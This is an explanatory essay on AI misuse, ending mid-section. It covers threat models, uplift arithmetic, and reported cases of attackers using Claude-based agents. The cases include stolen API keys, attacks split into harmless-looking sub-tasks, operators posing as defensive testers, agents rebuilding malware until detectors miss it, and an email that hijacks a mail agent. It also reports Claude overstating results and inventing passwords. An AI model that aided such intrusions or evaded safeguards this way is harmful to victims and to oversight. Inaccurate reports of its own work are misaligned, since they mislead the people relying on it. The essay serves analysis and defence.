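# Misuse of AI over the internet, and whether question-only systems and other restrictions can contain it

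## Who misuses AI, through what access, and four ways to contain it

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation to cause harm. It mostly involves general-purpose systems, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which people reach over the internet. Misusers often need little more than an account and a connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons as forms of misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state hackers, fraudsters, commercial spyware vendors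 and politically motivated individuals.

Most of the abilities involved are dual use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a programmer fix it or an attacker exploit it. Developers would like to remove only the dangerous abilities, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that nobody has managed this well and that it might damage the useful abilities too. So the practical question is mostly who gets to use an ability, and for what.

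### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly does something its developer did not intend. In a mistake, no one intends harm. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Structural risks are harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault. These risks need different remedies. Ordinary testing can catch many mistakes, but a person who wants to do damage responds to a refusal by changing the request and trying again.

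Shah and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines misuse more broadly, counting any catastrophe that follows from human decisions, including wars and a slow, unplanned decay of institutions. That may suit a study of threats to human survival, but it is too broad for judging an account check or a filter, which has to pick out people who act deliberately. The Google DeepMind definition is, if anything, slightly too narrow, because it requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. Deliberate harm is misuse even when the user is the developer, as when a government builds its own model to track dissidents.

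Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people give them, may make misuse worse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

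### How software without a body does harm

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training. It produces text, images, sound or video. This output can cause harm only if something carries it into the world.

Computer networks are the most direct route for AI misuse. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it carries out steps itself instead of only describing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) explains that a program around the model, called the wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. If the task calls for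 a tool, the model produces specially structured text that names it. The wrapper detects this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. A chatbot and an agent can therefore contain the same model and differ in whether a wrapper acts on the model's text.

In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, the AI system ran or coordinated the steps of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. These cases are misuse because people chose the targets.

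Misuse can also work through people who have been deceived, without anyone breaking into a system. A clerk who pays a false invoice is authorized to make payments, and a voter who believes a fabricated story passes it on without being asked.

Users often act on a model's output themselves. Someone who copies a command out of a chat window and runs it does by hand what a wrapper would have done. A user who follows a laboratory protocol supplies the lab space, materials and hands-on skill. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards agency, notes that public harm often takes a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The rest may require physical infrastructure or a way to distribute the result.

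### Individuals, groups and states

The usual scale for ranking attackers comes from a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft. It grades hacking operations by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is a hobbyist's attempt. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with roughly a thousand leading specialists working for several years on a budget of up to a billion dollars, supported by legal cover and infrastructure built up over decades.

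Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack scenarios on this scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with deceptive email at OC1, ransomware at OC3 and espionage at OC5. They left out attacks by hobbyists on power or water systems because they considered them unrealistic. But the scale grades operations, and an operation's grade is now weaker evidence of who ran it, since investigators can no longer infer a well-funded organisation from a sophisticated attack. According to Anthropic, an activist with stolen credentials, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims that would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier.

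Attackers' aims and patience have changed less. A lone attacker may want money or may have a cause. Criminal groups want money, and many of them scan the internet for unsecured systems and break into the ones they find. A state service wants particular secrets or particular people, so it can't switch to an easier target and keeps coming back. This difference matters for every safeguard, because an obstacle that takes two weeks to overcome may send a fraudster elsewhere, but a spy agency will put in the time.

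Individuals, criminal groups and states can all get a model of their own, out of any company's sight, but they differ in how good it is and when they can get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which only states and large companies can afford. But few attackers need to start from scratch, because they can use open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Rescorla notes that the smallest models run on a laptop, that the most capable need specialised machines, and that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leaders by six months to a year. An individual can therefore run a modest model today. A criminal group with money for hardware can run something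 close to the best open-weight model, and a state can do that or train its own.

### The chain from actor to harm

A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. NIST asks developers to write one for each kind of misuse, naming the attacker, the tasks that lead to harm, the model's relevance to each task and the harm itself. A threat model can also be laid out as five linked parts: actor, access, capability, missing step and harm. The missing step is whatever the actor wants the model's help with because they can't do it alone, or can't do it cheaply enough.

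The actor in this hypothetical case is a swindler who wants small Danish firms to pay false invoices. He works alone, has a few hundred euros and knows no Danish. His access is an ordinary chat account with an AI company, and the capability it gives him is fluent business Danish. He can already find company addresses, send email and open a bank account, so the missing step is a letter that a bookkeeper would believe. The harm is the money the firms lose.

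For such a plan to work, every step has to work. Murray and colleagues build their estimates on this rule and combine four quantities, which in the simplest form multiply:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

Here N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, D is the damage from one success, and each p is the chance that a required step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The rule is a simplification, since real attackers sometimes partly succeed, but it is enough to show how the swindler's business responds to changes. The table uses made-up monthly figures and assumes each success brings him 5,000 euros.

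| His situation | Letters sent | Believed | Paid | Money gets away | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help with the language | 2,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | €1,000 |
| Free translation program | 2,000 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | €4,000 |
| AI chat account | 4,000 | 20 | 4 | 2 | €10,000 |
| AI chat account, stricter bank | 4,000 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | €1,000 |

In the last row, the bank stops nineteen payments in twenty instead of one in two, and the swindler is back where he began, even though the AI still writes excellent Danish for him. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a defender can counter the fraud at a step that the AI system never touched.

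### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much more harm a person can do, or how much faster, with the AI system than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The hard part is working out what the person could have done without the AI system. The chat account multiplies the swindler's takings by two and a half compared with what he could have made using the free translation program. It multiplies them by ten compared with having no help at all, but few swindlers would work without help when the translation program is free.

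NIST therefore asks for the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. Murray and colleagues instead compare against a world in which attackers get no real benefit from any AI. Both baselines are legitimate, but the no-AI baseline measures how AI as a whole has affected crime, while the marginal one measures what changes if one company withholds one model. That change can be close to zero when attackers can download a free model of similar quality, so a large effect against the no-AI baseline doesn't show that closing an account would have helped.

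Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift: a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to target richer and better defended victims. The swindler's letters are only a quarter more convincing than those he wrote with the translation program, and most of his gain comes from writing twice as many. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by a security company, suggests that the mix varies with the attacker. A technical non-expert gains the skill to run an attack from end to end, while a crime ring gains the ability to attack hardened targets and mass-produce personal lures. A state, which already has experts, gains the capacity to run far more operations at once, and perhaps some entirely new kinds of attack.

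Estimates of uplift are not very reliable. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios, and that it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. But most of their figures come from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human specialists estimated only one scenario, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their estimates also considered only the AI systems of 2025.

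*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a useful order of questions: whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it compared with other methods and with a person working unaided, and whether anybody actually uses it that way. Evidence on the last question is biased because misusers hide, and the record includes only those who were caught. Anthropic adds another bias, which it acknowledges, by publishing its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but not of how common it is.

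### Where an attacker can get in

The chain follows one attacker through one plan. A defender also has to know every point where anyone could attack. Security specialists call these points together the attack surface, and in an AI service it has several layers.

The model's answers are the most exposed, because any customer can ask for a dangerous one. NIST calls this abuse of access that the company granted "unauthorised use", and distinguishes it from "unauthorised access", which covers break-ins and theft. Somebody can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them to give it similar abilities, which is called distillation.

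An agent's tools are the next layer. Each added tool lets an agent do more without retraining, whether the user is honest or not. Tools also let people without an account misuse the agent. Rescorla explains that a stranger can send an email whose text causes the recipient's mail-reading agent to hand over private messages.

Accounts and API keys are another means of access. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use an AI service through the key owner's account. If a thief uses the key, the owner gets the bill and is the first to be suspected. Anthropic found that an activist and a data-extortion ring had both used stolen keys.

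People can also get access without an account by copying the model's parameters. They then have the model permanently and can run it on machines that no company monitors. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study, reports 38 distinct ways to attack the parameters. Open-weight models don't need to be stolen because their parameters are already public. Their developers can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

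The outermost layer consists of targets outside the AI company: unpatched servers, mailboxes, the payment checks at the scammer's bank, and firms that make DNA to order. Shah and colleagues include hardening such targets among their mitigations, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

### Four measures and the links they go for

A question-only system, called an oracle in older literature, is an AI system that can only return answers. Because no software acts on its text, the model can describe the step a misuser is missing but can't carry it out. This measure targets the link between the model's capability and that step.

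An output filter, or classifier, is a second model or a rule that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Some filters score each exchange by its probability of harm, and some also check the model's internal activity. The user keeps their account, but the filter is meant to stop them from using the model's dangerous capabilities.

Verified access, which companies often call trusted access, means giving risky capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It applies at the start of the chain, between actor and access. Shah and colleagues would also let a developer tighten the limits on a user who repeatedly triggers its monitors.

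Isolated deployment means running a model on machines cut off from the public internet, for instance inside a ministry's own network. Outsiders cannot connect to the model, and an agent inside the network cannot reach targets outside it.

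## Break-ins by a lone activist and by a criminal group

Breaking into an organisation's network used to require several skills that few people combine: finding a way in, writing tools that suit the target, making sense of an unfamiliar system and sorting through the stolen files. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two sets of break-ins in which people handed much of this work to Claude. A lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, carried out the first. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for people or groups it has caught misusing its models.) Several criminals, labelled GTG-50014, carried out the second. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays.

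### The activist

In spring 2026 the activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. Programmers sometimes leave keys in software they publish. The activist built a scanner that looked for these keys, tested them and spread requests across the ones that worked, so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

The activist also chose the 42 targets, which were political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic doesn't name the political movement involved, but Loupia (2026) identifies it as the French far right in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, a story on the French technology site Clubic.

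Claude then worked inside a framework that divided the job among sub-agents. Some explored a target from the outside, and some carried on once the activist had a login. Others read program code for flaws or checked findings from different AI models. The activist didn't have to invent this arrangement, because ready-made attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which the campaign drew on, are free to download.

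The activist's most distinctive method of entry was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the publishing software behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let an outsider create an administrator account without a valid password. In a single session, the activist used Claude to develop and debug the attack, including a practice setup to test it on. The attack worked against at least four websites. Another target, a platform for managing political campaigns, had left a search function exposed. The activist set the task, and the agents queried the function repeatedly until they had copied about 140,000 records, which included users' political opinions.

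To keep access to one site after breaking in, the activist installed a hidden backdoor, added code that captured people's passwords as they logged in, and altered the backups so that restoring them would have let the activist back in. At a media outlet, the activist planted a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers while searching for the editors' logins. Anthropic attributes these steps to the activist and doesn't separate the code that Claude wrote from the rest.

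The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The stolen data included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

Claude's contribution is clearest in the search site the activist built next, alone, for looking up people affiliated with the movement by name. The site needed software to import stolen databases, match records about the same person across several leaks, put phone and identity numbers into a standard form and rank the results. The activist loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system, added the newly stolen material and published it on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides where a site is hosted. Hardly any of the code would have looked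 harmful on its own, because a search engine for a library catalogue needs most of the same parts.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates worked in separate clusters with their own tools, and the most striking figures in Anthropic's account come from different incidents.

One operator, also French-speaking, specialised in collecting credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. A token is a digital pass that spares a user or program from logging in again. On ten rented cloud servers, the operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. Those that worked went straight to a group on the messaging service Telegram, sorted into more than 100 types of source. A parallel operation gathered stolen tokens for GitHub, where programmers store their code. Most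 of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to the operator began with credentials from these two operations.

Anthropic doesn't specify what AI contributed to the app search. The scanner was an ordinary program that security teams also use, and a patient criminal could have run it without AI. So the figure of 1.8 million apps is weak evidence of Claude's abilities.

The AI made more difference after the first login. A stolen credential provides one point of entry, and the systems behind it vary from company to company. The affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data with a particular credential. Claude examined the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results, and repeated these steps until it had finished. According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems their agents were moving through. In one intrusion, the attackers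 went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

Another affiliate targeted companies that run software for other businesses, because these suppliers also hold their clients' data. The affiliate extracted roughly 200 client organisations' data from one supplier. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate systems, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

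In an attack on a different software supplier, people and AI shared the work more evenly. The attacker got in through a flaw in a web page. Claude then helped the attacker understand the supplier's programming interfaces, create tokens with greater privileges and build tools for exporting data in bulk. The break-in exposed data from thousands of client organisations.

The affiliates made money from the data themselves. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, and one attacker also claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two firms that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

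The affiliates also stole AI keys from victims during break-ins and switched to using them for their own attacks. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an identity platform.

Anthropic had described an extortion campaign of this kind once before, in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which files to take, suggest ransom amounts based on the victims' finances and draft the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. It was remarkable in 2025 for a single criminal to run such a campaign with an agent, but the method had spread well beyond one criminal by September 2026.

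### Familiar techniques, cheaper labour

Anthropic attributes the spread to the falling cost of the labour that used to set well-resourced attackers apart, such as exploring targets, building tools, breaking in and processing what they stole. The company says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive emails, all of which defenders have known about for years. The WordPress attack fits this description only loosely, because the flaw it used was new, although breaking into websites through flaws in their publishing software is an old method.

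A simple rule shows why that matters. An attacker who wants money will bother with a target when

$$p \times V > C$$

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success would bring in and C is the cost of an attempt, most of it skilled working time. Suppose a small firm would pay 10,000 euros to keep its files private, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. An attempt is then worth 500 euros on average. If it takes a skilled intruder three days at 300 euros a day, the intruder loses 400 euros per attempt and has no reason to try. If agents do the work while the intruder supervises for an hour, at a total cost of 100 euros, the same attempt earns 400 euros. The figures are invented, but the firm has become worth attacking even though neither the ransom nor the odds have risen. Stolen API keys lower the cost further.

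AI-assisted break-ins increase the risk most for firms with small or unusual systems. An unusual configuration used to give a company some protection, because an intruder might have to spend days learning it for little gain. Anthropic argues that this protection has gone, because a model can quickly make sense of an obscure system. The activist also had limited time, but could keep up with 42 targets alone because agents did much of the exploring and copying.

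But AI has made only part of the criminal business easier. People still chose the targets and handled the money. Someone has to negotiate a price, collect the payment without being caught, and judge whether a victim will believe a threat. An extortionist who can break into ten times as many companies can't necessarily extort ten times as many. More automation also doesn't always mean more damage. Anthropic says that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

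Anthropic's estimate of how much work AI saved is also a judgement, because it had no comparable campaign without AI to measure against. The claim that AI replaced a skilled team is plausible for the activist, who quickly found and exploited flaws, hid backdoors and built a large search platform. But the saving depends on how good a programmer the activist already was, which Anthropic doesn't establish. The claim is weaker for ShinyHunters, a collective that has been stealing data in bulk since about 2020, before capable coding agents existed. Its affiliates could probably have managed some of these break-ins without AI, though more slowly.

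### Sophistication as a clue

Cheaper labour also explains why Anthropic no longer relies on an attack's sophistication to judge who is behind it. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators had for decades attributed sophisticated operations to states and crude ones to amateurs or petty criminals.

An invented example shows how easily the clue could fail. Suppose investigators examine 100 break-ins by states, of which 60 look sophisticated, and 2,000 by everyone else, of which ten do. Attributing every sophisticated break-in to a state would be right in 60 cases out of 70, or 86 percent of the time. If AI raises the number of sophisticated break-ins by non-state attackers from ten to 200, the same guess is right in only 60 cases out of 260, or 23 percent, even though the states' behavior hasn't changed. Non-state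 attackers are so numerous that the clue fails even if only a tenth of their break-ins look sophisticated. A crude break-in is still a good sign that no state was involved, because states account for about 2 percent of the crude ones both before and after the change.

Anthropic's selection of notable cases can't show how many non-state attackers now run sophisticated operations, since it would leave out an activist who clumsily defaces one website. A proper test of whether technique still distinguishes states from other attackers would have investigators grade break-ins whose perpetrators are known, without telling them who was responsible.

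For now, Anthropic suggests that intent distinguishes attackers better than skill. The activist's targets and search site suggest a political motive, and the ShinyHunters affiliates' ransom demands suggest a financial one. Carelessness can also help distinguish attackers. The operator who searched the 1.8 million apps left a server address and several access tokens exposed, which an experienced spy service would try hard to avoid. But an attacker can fake a motive. A state that wanted to hurt a foreign political party could publish its donors' names on a site that looked like the work of a lone activist. Victims also usually have only the traces left on their own machines, whereas Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do.

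### Confirmation from outside

As the provider, Anthropic is well placed to know which commands Claude wrote and which results came back, but it knows less about what happened elsewhere. For example, it reports only that the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes.

The company also has an interest in how the cases look. It was planning to sell shares to the public when it published them, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. Admitting that criminals used Claude to rob companies is embarrassing, but publishing the cases also advertises how capable the models are and how closely the company watches its customers.

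Alexander Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, but that it contains no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic detects. Martin also notes that Anthropic published technical traces of several campaigns, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Security teams can search their own logs for these traces, which lets outsiders check parts of the account.

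French reporting gives some support to the account of the activist's campaign. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, describes a hacker who collected data on members of a far-right party, a training institute and an online forum, and on subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. Paquette adds that the hacker used at least one Chinese AI model besides Claude. This fits Anthropic's remark about sub-agents that checked findings from different models, and it means that Anthropic could have seen only part of the campaign. Paquette also leaves open whether one person or a team was responsible, and the claim that AI let one individual do a team's work depends on the hacker having acted alone.

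On the same day, Rahmoune (2026) reported in *Fuites chez Frontières* that security flaws at the magazine had put tens of thousands of subscribers' data at risk. The report makes a theft there more believable, but it doesn't establish who carried it out or with what tools. Neither the French police nor the victims appear to have confirmed the campaign publicly.

The ShinyHunters cases are harder to check because Anthropic doesn't name the victims. An outsider can't easily match "an airline" or "a technology provider" to a breach a company has announced. CyberScoop repeats the figures for the stolen tokens and the three-hour takeover, but attributes them to Anthropic, so its story doesn't count as a second source. There is good evidence that agents did much of the technical work in both cases, but weaker evidence about how much the attackers could have done without them.

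### Would the four measures have stopped them?

A question-only system would not have slowed the attackers, because they could have supplied their own wrapper with a free framework and an API key. If Anthropic had also blocked such wrappers, someone would have had to copy each command by hand, which would have made the fastest thefts too laborious to be worthwhile. Claude could still have written the WordPress attack and the search site as plain text. An output filter would have had a fair chance of catching the attack code, but much less chance of catching the search site's code, which looks ordinary. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards, though this may partly reflect who had access to them. Verified access could have kept out criminals who opened their own accounts, but not the activist, who used legitimate customers'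 keys. Isolated deployment would have kept Claude from both the activist and the criminals, but also from every ordinary customer who uses it over the internet. If Paquette is right about the Chinese model, the activist could have continued at least part of the campaign without Claude.

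## State espionage and surveillance

The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates chose their targets and left most of the technical work to agents. Anthropic had already described this division of labour in GTG-1002, a spy operation it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its original report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), started a debate about how much of the work the AI had done.

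### GTG-1002

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. It ran Claude Code inside a framework that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to sub-agents. Each job looked like ordinary security work on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. Most of their hacking tools were free programs that real security testers use.

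A person started each campaign by entering a target. Claude explored the target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested attacks. People decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude searched a victim's database for two to six hours, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes to approve what to copy. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

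Claude's mistakes also hindered the spies. It frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. The spies had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over autonomy

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reported that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that outsiders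 still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools would have handled anyway. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and doubted the 90 percent figure.

Anthropic also had to correct its figure for the rate of requests. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

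In reply, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded to CyberScoop that people had built the framework, that this was the hardest part of the system, and that Claude didn't go from exploring a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results. He said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but thought it would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with companies and research labs.

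This dispute is partly about what the 80 to 90 percent is a share of. Suppose people spend 200 hours building a framework for a campaign that involves 100 hours of tactical work, and the AI does 85 of those 100 hours. The AI has then done 85 percent of the tactical work but only 28 percent of all the work. If the group uses the framework for ten such campaigns, the AI's share of all the work rises to 71 percent. The hours are invented, but the example shows how Klein and the critics can both be right. It also suggests that the critics' point weakens over time, since attackers can now download a framework like PentAGI instead of building one.

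Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, made a bolder claim under oath in December 2025. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham estimated that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of work that previously required humans. That estimate is hard to reconcile with what Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science, that state-backed groups have used automation for years. If an ordinary scanner would have done a task anyway, using Claude for it saved no human labour. Neither Klein nor Graham gave the breakdown by task that would settle Easterly's question. Graham did confirm that most of the break-in attempts failed.

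Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, probably gives the most convincing reading, which is that the attacks themselves were trivial but their largely self-driven coordination was new. Anthropic's analysts took a similar view in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 even though the group used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk attackers.

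It is also unclear why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would do better to build its own system, where no American company could watch, and concluded that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. The evidence that led Anthropic to China is consistent with either a deliberate signal or ordinary spying. The targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. But Anthropic's later cases count against Saade's theory. In 2026 it found several Chinese security bodies using Claude for daily paperwork, which makes no sense as a signal. A simpler explanation is that the hackers chose Claude because it was good and easy to get.

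### GTG-20006

The Russian operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 went further than GTG-1002 in that its agents also maintained the spies' tools. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

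Anthropic found that the group had planned to target, scouted or attacked more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

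The group repeatedly sought information about drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied the parts and what the company planned to release next. It also took control of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it redirect guests' traffic and try to infect their devices. It looked especially for guests with ties to Ukraine.

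AI played a part in every stage, from drawing up target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. Other agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When a product did, agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection, then redeployed it.

The evidence here is better than for GTG-1002, because another company, Microsoft, could examine the infected networks and the malware itself. Microsoft (2026) attributes the hotel attacks to a part of Midnight Blizzard and traces the group's use of AI back to February 2026. It also watched the group revise its main malware rapidly. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help.

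### Why rebuilding shifts the cost

Security products catch much malware by signature, a pattern that matches a known piece of malicious code. Signatures favour defenders because one victim's discovery can protect every customer of the same product, while the attacker has to write something new. How much this hurts depends on two delays:

$$\text{share of time the malware goes unrecognised} = \frac{d}{d + r}$$

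Here d is the number of days defenders need to spot a new version and distribute a signature, and r is the number of days the attacker then needs to build the next one. Suppose d is 10. An attacker who needs 30 days to rebuild has working malware a quarter of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding to one day, the malware works 91 percent of the time, even though the defenders are as quick as before. To get back to a quarter, the defenders would have to find and block each new version within eight hours. They must still investigate every version, while the attacker pays for some computing time.

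These figures are made up, and Anthropic doesn't report how long the Russian agents took or how many rounds they needed. It says only that capable attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory". The argument also applies mainly to signatures. A program that copies a whole mailbox behaves much the same however often someone rewrites it, so defenders can look for the behaviour instead. That isn't a complete defence, since Microsoft found that some of the malware evaded one of the company's behavioural checks, and some of it stopped victims' machines from receiving new signatures.

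AI companies can also interrupt the loop by banning the accounts that run it, but only if they look for them. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, wrote in a post that Martin quotes that outsiders know about these operations only because Anthropic investigated them. He added that companies will stop publishing such cases if nobody rewards or requires publication.

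### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

Much of what a security service wants to know about its critics is already in public posts and group chats, but it takes many people to read them, and they are often in languages the service's staff don't know. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic banned accounts in China, Iran, Mali and elsewhere that used Claude to do this reading.

One Chinese operation, GTG-14010, was looking for informants. Its targets were Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had recently joined the new Syrian army in units that Beijing considers terrorist. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

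The operator first used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned this material into Chinese-language records, matched accounts that belonged to the same person, and picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also marked those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Only someone who can call on the Chinese police could use those relatives as leverage.

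The operator, who knew no Arabic, then spent several days writing to people who might have access to the units, and offered some of them money for information. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the wording, military terms and psychology were convincing. Finally, it formatted the results as reports, which Anthropic suspects were meant for a case officer. Claude refused to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale.

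A translation program could have given the operator readable Arabic, but the AI added the dialect, the coaching and the sorting of thousands of messages into a shortlist, which used to take an interpreter and several analysts. The case shows that one person could run such an approach. It doesn't show that the approach worked, because Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform.

### "Stability maintenance" in Chinese cities

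The second case, GTG-14021, involved the Chinese state more directly. Anthropic found three users with links to city-level security bodies who used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

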